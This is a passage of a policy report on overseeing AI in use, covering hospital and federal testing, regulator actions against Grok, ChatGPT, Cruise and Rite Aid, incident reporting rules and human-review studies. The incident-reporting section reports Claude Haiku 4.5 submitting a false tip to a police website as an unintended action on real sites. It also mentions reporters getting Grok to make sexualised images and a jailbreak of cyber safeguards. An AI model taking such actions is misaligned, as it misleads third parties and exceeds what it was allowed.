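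Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, found that among hospitals that did not check most of their predictive models in any of the three ways, 28% were already using generative AI in their records systems in 2024. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of all hospitals used generative AI in 2025, most often to write notes from recorded consultations. Their survey has no comparable testing rates. Hospitals can't check these notes the way they check risk scores, because someone has to compare each note with what the patient and doctor said.

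### Federal agencies and the April 2026 deadline

Most US hospitals can choose whether to test, but federal agencies have less choice. Memorandum M-25-21 gave them until April 3, 2026 to apply minimum practices to high-impact AI or stop using it. These practices include testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, staff training and a way for people to appeal.

Shortly after the deadline, FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reported on 28 agencies. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which had the most to report, filled in all nine compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast examinations. It moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that did not meet the requirements.

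Other agencies' public records were less complete. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory listed the monitoring plan as unfinished and the independent review as not yet done. The State Department gave no information about appeals for its two remaining high-impact uses. GSA, whose contract clause secures the right to test, published an inventory that doesn't sort uses by risk. The departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation had not posted updates. Homeland Security's uses include a face-recognition app that agents point at people to identify them.

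An agency's chief AI officer may waive a required practice if following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. FedScoop found that few agencies were using waivers. It described one case, in which the Department of Energy waived independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, even though the department had classed the tool as not high-impact and the requirement therefore didn't apply.

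Agencies could also avoid the requirements by reclassifying a tool, which was easier than getting a waiver. The Department of Energy reclassified two Microsoft Copilot products as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. Those decisions may well be correct, since an office assistant need not affect anyone's rights or safety. But because agencies have this option, a low number of waivers is not good evidence of compliance.

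The agencies fill in the inventories themselves, and a completed field doesn't show how demanding the test was. But the inventories are more useful than the hospital survey in one respect, because they name individual tools where the survey gives a national percentage. A journalist or a patient can therefore ask Veterans Affairs about a particular breast-examination tool.

### Asking an outsider to check

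A buyer that doesn't trust its own tests, or its supplier's, could ask an independent specialist to examine the system. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype of such a process. In the paper, "assurance" means checking both how a team built and introduced a system and how well the system works. This requires the organisation's cooperation, unlike audits that outsiders publish without a company's help.

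The assessor begins by finding the people who fill six roles, from the leaders who wanted the system to the people it affects. Each answers questions about the stages they were involved in, from whether the organisation needed AI to how it monitors the system. The team must also hand over its data, code, models and documentation. The assessor then grades each part of the work from "lagging" to "industry-leading", with separate grades for process and outcome, and recommends improvements. The lowest overall grade is for teams that don't give enough access for an evaluation.

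The researchers tried this process on two systems. They interviewed four people about a private company's tool for labelling documents, and seven about a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They also asked six experts for their opinions of the process.

The interviews did uncover two problems that accuracy figures would not show. Managers had wanted the document tool partly to show that the company was doing something with AI, and its designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". A person who would use the housing tool had no way to find out how it affected people seeking homes.

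The trial could not show that assurance makes AI systems safer. The company had already abandoned the document tool, and the researchers did not check later whether either organisation had improved. They also did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, so they left the half of their method that covers outcomes largely untested. They interviewed no one the housing tool would affect. The accounting firm PwC, which could gain from a market in assurance, sponsored the research centre that helped fund the work.

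Getting organisations to agree to an assessment may be harder than designing the questions. One of the experts, a lawyer at a car company, could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. A large buyer could change that by making an assessment a condition of purchase. The assessment would still cost money, and a small buyer would have less power to insist on it.

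### Can small buyers afford to test?

Cost is the most obvious objection to expecting every buyer to test. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, Nong's team listed it among the likely reasons why hospitals don't, along with a lack of technical skill or financial incentive and a belief that testing isn't required. A rural hospital with 20 beds is unlikely to employ a data scientist, so telling it to test AI the way the University of Michigan does won't help.

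Some checks take fairly little work. For example, a nurse or doctor could review the records of 100 patients whom a tool had flagged. If 14 of those alerts were right, the share of all the tool's alerts that were right would probably be between about 8% and 22%. That range is narrow enough to rule out the 47% that a supplier's figures might have led the hospital to expect.

Finding the cases that a tool misses takes much more work. In the earlier example with one ill patient in fifty, the tool misses 4 of the 886 patients it doesn't flag. Staff would have to review about 220 of those patients' records to find a single missed case, and many more to estimate how often the tool misses cases. Checking for bias requires even more records. A small hospital may see only a few patients a month who speak little of the local language, so it could use a triage tool for years without seeing enough of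 these patients to notice that the tool ranks them too low.

Hospitals can share this part of the work. In the 2026 sepsis study, four health systems agreed on a definition and a method, each ran the analysis on its own records, and they combined the results without exchanging patient data. Twenty small hospitals could do the same and pay for one analyst between them. Hospitals that belong to a larger system probably already benefit from similar sharing, which may be partly why they test so much more often than independent ones. The American Medical Informatics Association has asked the US health department to support shared test data and evaluation methods, which would help independent hospitals.

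One hospital's test results may not apply at another, as the four health systems' very different thresholds show. They are even less likely to apply when each hospital trains the model on its own patients, because the hospitals are then using slightly different models. A group can share the method, the analyst and the search for rare failures, but each hospital still needs to review a sample of its own alerts and repeat the check when its patients or the software change.

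## What can a regulator do about an AI system already in use?

A hospital that finds a fault in its triage tool can stop using the tool, but that protects only its own patients. A regulator can make the supplier fix the fault for every hospital in its territory, including those that never tested the tool. A regulator may also be able to demand information, order changes, impose a fine, require a recall, suspend a permit, ban a use, order a company to delete a model, or block a service, listed roughly from weakest to strongest. Its powers depend on the law it enforces, and few regulators have all of these.

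### Demanding information and ordering changes

In 2026 regulators in many countries acted against the chatbot Grok. Its developer, xAI, has the same owner as the social network X, and people can use Grok on X or on its own website. On December 23 and 24, 2025, xAI added a button to X for editing images, including other people's photographs. Within days, users were making sexualised pictures of real women and children. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) cites a nonprofit group's estimate that users made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including more than 23,000 of children.

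Regulators began by asking X questions about Grok. *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) records that Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, contacted X on January 5 and gave it until January 9 to explain itself. The European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year, which takes little effort and preserves evidence while officials decide what to do.

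Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on January 12. It can fine companies that don't answer its requests accurately and on time. Its questions led to at least one repair without a fine. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), some pornography that X had placed behind age checks was still visible to accounts that hadn't passed them, and X fixed this immediately. But that fault had little to do with the reports about Grok. By mid-October, Ofcom still hadn't decided the main question, whether X had protected people from illegal images.

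A demand for information is less useful if the company has not kept it. When Canada's privacy commissioner asked how many harmful images Grok had produced, X reported removing 126 posts after complaints from users in Canada. xAI said it had no reliable way to count the images made on Grok's own site and app. EU law requires X to assess its own risks every year, but *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three reports had assessed Grok. In one report, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

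xAI and X changed Grok under pressure. On January 9, xAI limited image generation to paying subscribers (Fortune, 2026). On January 14, X announced that the Grok account could no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*).

Nine Reuters reporters then tested Grok with clothed photographs of themselves and one another. According to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, it produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January, often after a reporter said that the person did not consent. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused identical or near-identical requests. The reporters chose their own prompts, so these rates don't show how often ordinary users succeeded. But the tests show that the change worked less well on the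 chatbot than on Grok's public posts, where such images were no longer appearing in the same numbers. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material was still on the platform.

Ordering a company to make a change is a stronger step, but some regulators can't take it. Canada's privacy commissioner found in June that X and xAI had broken privacy law. He had recommended that they suspend the tool until safeguards were in place, according to Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*, but he could not compel them to do so. He used the case to ask for powers to fine companies and issue binding orders.

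A Dutch court did have that power, and in March it ordered xAI to stop generating nonconsensual sexual images of people living in the Netherlands. It also ordered X to stop offering Grok for as long as the violations continued. Each company faced a penalty of €100,000 a day. Offlimits, one of the two nonprofits behind the case, had concluded that regulators were moving too slowly (Jahangir, 2026, *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*). The companies assured the court that safeguards introduced in January had solved the problem, but Offlimits had made a sexualised video of a real person on March 9, the day the companies wrote to deny that this was possible.

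Both companies argued that the users who typed the requests were responsible. The Canadian commissioner and the Dutch court each rejected this argument because the companies controlled what Grok could do.

### Fines

A fine punishes a company for what it has done, but doesn't by itself change the system. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has used both fines and emergency orders. On March 20, 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations (PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*). Ten days later, the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and restored it in late April, after adding clearer privacy notices, a question about age and a form people could use to opt out of having their data used to train models.

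The Garante did not fine OpenAI until December 2024. It imposed a €15 million penalty, partly because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. A Rome court suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it a year later (Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026)).

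ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority’s Order* (2026) explains that EU privacy law gives cross-border cases to the regulator in the country where a company has its main European base. Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish company in February 2024, so the Garante should have handed the case to the Irish regulator. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. The emergency order had changed ChatGPT within a month, but the fine led to three years of legal work and was not paid.

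The Garante's action against Replika, a companion chatbot from the company Luka, also began with an emergency order. In February 2023, after press reports and its own tests, the authority stopped Luka from processing Italians' data because the app had no real age check and could give sexual replies to children. Luka added an age check in response, but when the Garante fined the company €5 million two years later, it found that the check still had serious gaps.

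### Recalls and permits

On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over.

California requires a permit for driverless cars, so its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could suspend Cruise's permits without first winning a court case. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives two main grounds for the suspension, that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* reports that the company had failed to disclose full details of a collision. Cruise maintained that it had shared its video promptly.

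The suspension had no end date. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver, but had to satisfy the DMV before removing the driver again. Cruise also halted its robotaxis across the country, which California had not required, according to *Cruise Shuts Down Self-Driving Cars Due to California Safety Concerns*.

In November Cruise also recalled 950 cars through the federal road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). A software recall usually means an update, and this one made the cars stay still after a similar crash. A recall repairs one known fault wherever the product is in use. Suspending a permit also protects people from faults that nobody has found yet, but only within the regulator's territory. Most AI systems don't need a permit, so most regulators can't use this option.

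### Banning a use and deleting a model

The US Federal Trade Commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for surveillance. The agency said in its December 2023 complaint that the chain had used the technology in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. The system produced thousands of false matches, and employees acting on these matches followed or searched customers, or called the police. False matches were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods.

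As a buyer, Rite Aid skipped nearly every check. According to the FTC, the company never asked either of its suppliers whether the technology had been tested for accuracy, used blurry pictures from security cameras and phones, and did not track how often matches were wrong. The FTC acted against Rite Aid as the deployer, although the same technology might have worked better for a more careful company.

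Rite Aid had switched the system off in 2020, when Reuters was investigating it, so the order came too late to protect customers from those cameras. The order did stop the chain from using the system again. It also required Rite Aid to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and to tell other companies that held them to do the same. Deletion stops a company from continuing to benefit from data it should not have collected. Deleting a general-purpose model would be much harder to justify, because every product built on it would stop working too.

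Lawmakers can also ban a use for everyone. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people in pictures took effect in December 2026. The Commission's Grok case is still unresolved, and Vergnolle doubts that new rules are better than enforcing the old ones. But older laws have gaps. The UK's Online Safety Act does not cover a chatbot that interacts with only one user at a time, doesn't search several websites and can't generate pornography, according to Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms*.

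### Blocking or withdrawing a service

Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, 2026, and Malaysia restricted it a day later, becoming the first countries to do so (Ng and Tarigan (2026), in *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*). The Philippines followed. A block stops harmless uses as well as harmful ones, and determined users can often bypass it with software that hides their location.

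Indonesia agreed to restore access on February 1, after X promised to comply with its laws (RTHK's *Indonesia to restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026)). X had submitted a written list of measures, including stronger technical safeguards and limits on some features, according to MLex's *Indonesia to conditionally restore Grok access after X Corp compliance pledge* (2026). It is hard to tell what the blocks achieved, because xAI had restricted image generation the day before the first one and European regulators were pressing it at the same time. The restoration also came only days after the Reuters reporters obtained 29 images from 43 requests.

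The US government made a developer withdraw two models without a law written for that purpose. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, citing a possible "jailbreak", a way round the models' safeguards against cyberattacks. Graylin and Rosenwasser explain that Anthropic could not tell its users' nationalities in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. The order was a letter that required a licence for any export and treated access by a foreign employee as an export (Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026)).

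Two weeks later the department let selected companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again, saying that "appropriate safeguards" were in place (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos but Major Questions Remain*). Both models returned on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the wider result a licensing system in practice.

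Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* pointed out that the government did not publish the order when it issued it. Outsiders therefore could not judge how serious the weakness was. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether export law covers a model that stays on its developer's computers. An earlier Lawfare analysis noted that the government reportedly planned no similar controls on other models with comparable abilities, so some saw the order as a continuation of its dispute with Anthropic. The case shows how fast a government can act, but it is weak evidence that the order made anyone safer.

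### How quickly the actions worked

| Action | Delay | Who changed the system | Did the change last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency order on Replika | Weeks after press reports | Luka, the adapter | Partly; the age check still had gaps in 2025 |
| Emergency order on ChatGPT | 10 days after the data leak | OpenAI, the developer | OpenAI kept the choice to refuse training |
| Suspension of Cruise's permits | 22 days after the crash | Cruise, as developer and deployer | Yes; General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in 2024 |
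| Ban on Rite Aid's face recognition | Over three years after use ended | Rite Aid, the deployer, before the order | Yes; the chain closed in 2025 |
| Indonesia's block of Grok | 17 days after the new button | xAI and X, as developer and deployer | Partly |
| Export order to Anthropic | Date of discovery not public | Anthropic, the developer | Withdrawal lasted 19 days |

The fast actions were all provisional. None required a regulator to prove a violation first, and most made the company show that its system was safe enough to return. Final decisions took much longer and changed less. But a provisional order can be wrong, and a company may lose a great deal of business before anyone reviews it. Somebody noticed the harm in all of these well-known cases, so they can't show how often regulators miss it.

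### Incident reporting

Regulators learned about Grok from the news. Mandatory incident reporting is meant to help them learn of problems sooner, including faults that never make the news. In the triage example, a nurse would first have to notice that the tool had ranked a seriously ill patient too low. She would tell the hospital, and the hospital would tell the supplier. The supplier would decide whether the case met the legal definition of an incident, investigate it and report to the regulator before a deadline. The regulator could then demand more information, order a repair and warn other hospitals. If anyone fails to act, the later steps may not happen.

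Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies that make or operate automated vehicles to report crashes. The EU AI Act includes a duty to report serious incidents with high-risk systems, which include emergency triage tools. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the largest models.

| | NHTSA order, as amended in 2025 | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | California's SB 53 |
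|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Vehicle makers and operators named by NHTSA | The system's provider; deployers must alert it | Developers of very large models |
| What they report | Crashes with the automation on within the previous 30 seconds | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights | "Critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control that injures someone |
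| Deadline | Five days for serious crashes; monthly for many minor ones | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Who receives reports | NHTSA | The national authority where the incident occurred | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| What the public sees | Individual reports, with some details removed | No general duty to publish | A yearly anonymous summary, from 2027 |

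The driving order has the simplest test, because a crash is hard to miss and the company doesn't have to decide whether the software caused it. The EU rule covers more kinds of harm, but its reporting deadline depends on someone seeing a likely link between the system and the injury. A hospital may not suspect the software when a patient's condition worsens in the waiting room. If the triage tool counts as a medical device, injuries are reported under existing medical device rules, and the AI Act requires reports only of fundamental rights breaches. The EU has postponed its main requirements for high-risk systems until at least December 2027, so there is little experience to judge the rule by. Under a separate rule, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must already report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

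A company can also file a misleading report. Cruise reported the San Francisco crash to NHTSA but left out that its car had dragged the woman, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. NHTSA could catch the omission because there was a video and other officials had seen it.

A smaller incident in 2026 would probably have fallen outside all three rules. In July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police marked it as spam. Anthropic disclosed the tip on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, along with other unintended actions that Claude had taken on real websites. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026).

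No car crashed, nobody was hurt, and a single false tip doesn't resemble the loss of control that SB 53 describes. Even if SB 53 had applied, its 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer that notices nothing for two months has missed no deadline. The police could not have identified the problem either, because they had the tip but no reason to think that an AI model had written it. Anthropic had the model's records but had not spotted the problem in them.

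A rule could require developers to review records of what their agents do on outside websites and to tell the owner of an affected site directly. It would also need to cover near misses, because a model that sends one harmless false tip might send a thousand, or a more convincing one that leads police to the wrong person. However, regulators would receive many trivial reports and need staff to sort them.

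### Staff, expertise and access

Regulators are often short of such staff. The EU's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models across 27 countries, had a little over 125 employees in 2025. Ofcom said it dropped part of its X investigation to make timely progress on the rest. Companies also need staff to carry out a regulator's orders. Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025.

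Some useful checks need little expertise. The Reuters test required nine people, their photographs and 98 requests. Ofcom planned a similar test for February and March 2026, in which researchers would use Ofcom-managed accounts and devices to observe how X and Grok behaved (Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*). A company can't easily hide a fault from such a test if it doesn't know which accounts belong to the regulator. But the test shows only what the system produces. To find out why a filter failed, or whether a repair will work against new wording, officials need internal records and someone who can interpret them.

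Canada's commissioner drew on written answers from X and xAI and on public sources. He accepted that the companies had added several layers of safeguards, but left the case unresolved because they had not demonstrated that the safeguards worked. A regulator with few engineers can also require a company to supply evidence that its safeguards work, and refuse to close the case without it.

Regulators could also save work by sharing what they find. But Tech Policy Press' *Regulators Are Going After Grok and X* reports that the regulators' international network has no enforcement powers, and that national laws limit what members can tell one another. Several regulators therefore investigated the same chatbot separately and asked the same two companies similar questions.

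## Do organisations carry out the duties placed on them as users of AI?

A regulator can't watch every hospital ward or hiring office, so some laws place duties on the organisations that use AI. Nobody knows how many of these organisations carry them out. The main European duties have not started yet, and Colorado's start in January 2027. New York City has had a law on hiring tools since July 2023, but employers there largely decide for themselves whether it covers them. There is better evidence on one common duty, having a person check what the AI recommends, and it suggests that reviewers often miss mistakes.

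### What deployers have to do

Articles 26 and 27 of the EU AI Act contain the longest list of duties, which apply to deployers of high-risk systems. In the triage example, the hospital would have to follow the supplier's instructions, so it couldn't use the tool on children if the instructions ruled that out. It would have to assign oversight to trained people with the authority to overrule the tool. It would also have to keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months, watch for problems, and suspend use if the tool appeared dangerous. The hospital would have to tell staff about the tool before introducing it, and tell patients that it helps to set their priority.

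Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's effects on people's rights before they first use it. It applies mainly to public bodies and companies that provide public services, but also to deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The deployer must describe which groups the system will affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong. Before using a tool to rank patients, a hospital that did this properly might consider how it could harm those who speak little of the local language.

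The EU has postponed these duties, along with other requirements, after its institutions reached a political agreement in May (mentioned in Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). The duties will start in December 2027 instead of August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Colorado reduced deployers' duties before they took effect. Its 2024 AI law would have required deployers to take reasonable care and to assess their systems' impact every year. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the state scrapped that law before its start date of June 30, 2026, and dropped both requirements.

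The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies when software "materially influences" a decision about someone's education, job, housing, credit, insurance, health care or essential public services. The state's attorney general enforces it, and violations carry penalties of up to $20,000 each. Until 2030, the attorney general must first give a company 60 days' notice and a chance to fix the problem, according to the legislature's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*.

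| Duty | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Colorado's SB 26-189 | New York City's Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Required | No separate duty | No duty |
| Human oversight | Throughout use, by trained people with authority | Review on request after a bad outcome, where "commercially reasonable" | No duty |
| Keeping records | Logs for at least six months | Compliance records for three years | Published audit results |
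| Telling people | Workers, and people whom the decisions concern | Notice before use; explanation within 30 days of a bad outcome | Notice to applicants |
| Assessing effects | Rights assessment by some deployers | No duty | Independent bias audit every year |
| Start | December 2027 or August 2028 | January 1, 2027 | July 2023 |

Colorado's start date has not changed so far. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned in May that a legal challenge by xAI could delay it, but in late November *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave the date as January 1. The attorney general has to adopt detailed rules by that day.

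### New York's missing audits

Local Law 144 covers employers in New York City that use an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote people. Each year an independent auditor must test the tool for race and gender bias. The employer must publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. The law does not ban biased tools, but its supporters expected publicity to push employers towards fairer ones and to let applicants avoid those that were biased.

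The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool shortlists 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. A common rule of thumb in US employment law treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

Four months after enforcement began, 155 students at Cornell University searched for these audits as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, report that the students found 18 audits and 13 notices among 391 employers. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. Only 11 of the 391 had posted both.

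These figures do not show that 95% of the employers broke the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if its score is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or can overrule a conclusion reached in another way. Two employers could use identical software and have different duties, depending on how much weight their recruiters give the score. Outsiders can't see that weight, and the law gives them no formal way to challenge the employer's account of it.

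An employer with no posted audit may not use such a tool, or may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may be unaware of the law, still be looking for an auditor, have posted the audit where the students couldn't find it, or have had an audit done and kept the results private. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that visibly comply, but they can't work out how many of the others are required to.

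Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York to comply. The law had changed that employer's behaviour, though a search for audits would find none from it.

The published results were suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Some auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. That could be rational, since a bad result might help a rejected applicant sue, while the city's fine for not publishing is at most $547,500 a year. The published audits are therefore poor evidence of how fair hiring tools are in general. The sample also consisted largely of employers that hire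 Cornell graduates, and shops or warehouses may behave differently.

Even an honest, published audit can miss bias. City guidance lets a supplier merge data from several employers, and *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) objects that this blurs the differences between jobs. Suppose a tool shortlists 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women for a warehouse job, and 40 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women for an office job. Each job has an impact ratio of 0.67, but the merged data show 100 of 200 men and 100 of 200 women shortlisted, a perfect ratio of 1.

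### What the state's auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law in its first two years. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the auditors phoned the city's information line with test complaints, 75% of the calls went to the wrong place. One caller was advised to complain to the employer.

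The department relied mainly on complaints, and *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that the department received two in two years. Misdirected calls can explain only part of the low number. Applicants can't complain about a missing audit if they don't know that software scored them, and they are least likely to know when the employer breaks the law by not telling them.

The department had also checked 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential violations, involving matters such as the quality of the companies' audits, the independence of those who carried them out and whether the companies had posted the results. Timko and Schmidt note in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these companies came from lists of employers with published audits. The problems therefore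 arose among employers that had at least tried to comply, and the comparison doesn't cover those that published no audit. Timko and Schmidt's firm sells help with such audits, but their account includes the city's side.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. The lack of evidence is only weak evidence of compliance, because a department that waits for complaints would see few violations even if they were widespread. It agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full, including better complaint handling and closer checks of audits, but declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Wright and colleagues had understood the law to give the department no power to look for such violations, but the comptroller concluded that it had the power and rarely used it.

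### Do human reviewers catch mistakes?

Local Law 144 doesn't require anyone to oversee a hiring tool, but the EU and Colorado laws both rely on human reviewers. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies of this kind and argued that people are mostly bad at the oversight expected of them. He also thinks these policies can do harm, because a reviewer's presence makes a poor system look safe enough to adopt, and the reviewer may then take the blame for its mistakes. Green proposes that agencies show that oversight works for a particular use before they rely on it.

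Experiments in 2025 mostly supported his doubts. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some received discriminatory advice, and others received advice from a system programmed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either kind, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness.

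In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations with help from a simulated AI. Participants who had no AI, or an unbiased one, chose equally qualified white and non-white candidates at the same rate. When the AI strongly favoured one group, participants favoured that group up to 90% of the time. They were online volunteers with no job to fill, so they may have taken less care than a recruiter would. This objection applies less to the first experiment, because its participants were professionals.

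Training doesn't reliably stop people from relying on bad AI advice. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave six written cases and diagnostic advice from ChatGPT to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Half of the doctors received sound advice throughout, and the others received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The first group scored 85% on average and the second 73%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Since nobody worked without AI, some of this gap may be due to good advice helping the first group, as well as bad advice misleading the second.

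Reviewers have done better in some conditions. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen reports of child neglect see a computer's risk score for each family. A technical fault caused the system to show some wrong scores, and Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the system's recommendation when the score was wrong. The staff also had the caller's account and the family's records, and they were free to disagree with the score. The study covered real decisions with serious consequences, but it looked at only one office and the errors were not assigned at random.

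People also seem less likely to disagree with AI when doing so takes more work. Jacob Beck and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check AI suggestions in an image-labelling task. Those who had to correct each error they reported accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to report errors. People sceptical of AI caught more errors. In Wilson's experiment, participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes about the job.

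Colorado's definition of "meaningful human review" includes several of these conditions. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the decision, consider the primary evidence, and know the main factors behind the output. The reviewer must also not "default to the system output", which is hard to verify, but a deployer could measure it. If a local test shows that a tool wrongly rejects ten in every 100 applicants, and recruiters reverse only two rejections per 100 applicants, they have missed at least eight mistakes. A deployer could also add a few known errors to the reviewers' work and count how many they catch.

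### The risks that a supplier leaves behind

A deployer may be given a task that the software makes difficult. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment*, studied a recruitment tool that a municipality was considering. Using documents, a demonstration and 14 interviews, they mapped what information went into each step of the decision, who or what acted on it, and where the result went. They then looked for places where an error could enter and traced whom it could affect.

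The tool's chatbot asks candidates set questions. Separate models usually score each answer, and the tool ranks candidates by their weighted total. The supplier had tested its most-used scoring models and found no detectable bias by gender or ethnicity. It also said that the tool only supports recruiters, who make the decisions.

Recruiters could open every answer and see its score, but they couldn't change a score or the ranking. With hundreds of applicants, accepting the list would be far less work than questioning it. The supplier also sent some interviews to outside human assessors, who read the whole interview and so could pick up more clues about a candidate's background. Recruiters couldn't tell which scores came from people. The supplier's tests covered neither problem fully, so the municipality would have had to deal with both. The supplier described the tool as mere support, which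 in effect made recruiters responsible for errors that the tool's design made hard to find and correct.

How much this matters depends on where the municipality puts the tool. The researchers compared three options:

- As a first filter, the tool removes some candidates, and recruiters then judge the rest without seeing its scores. Recruiters keep most of their independence, though they may never look at someone whom the filter wrongly removed.
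- Alongside video interviews, the tool gives recruiters a second score. They have more information, but no rule for what to do when the two scores disagree.
- As a replacement for the interviews, the tool produces the shortlist alone. Recruiters still make the final choice, but they have lost the evidence they would need to question the list.

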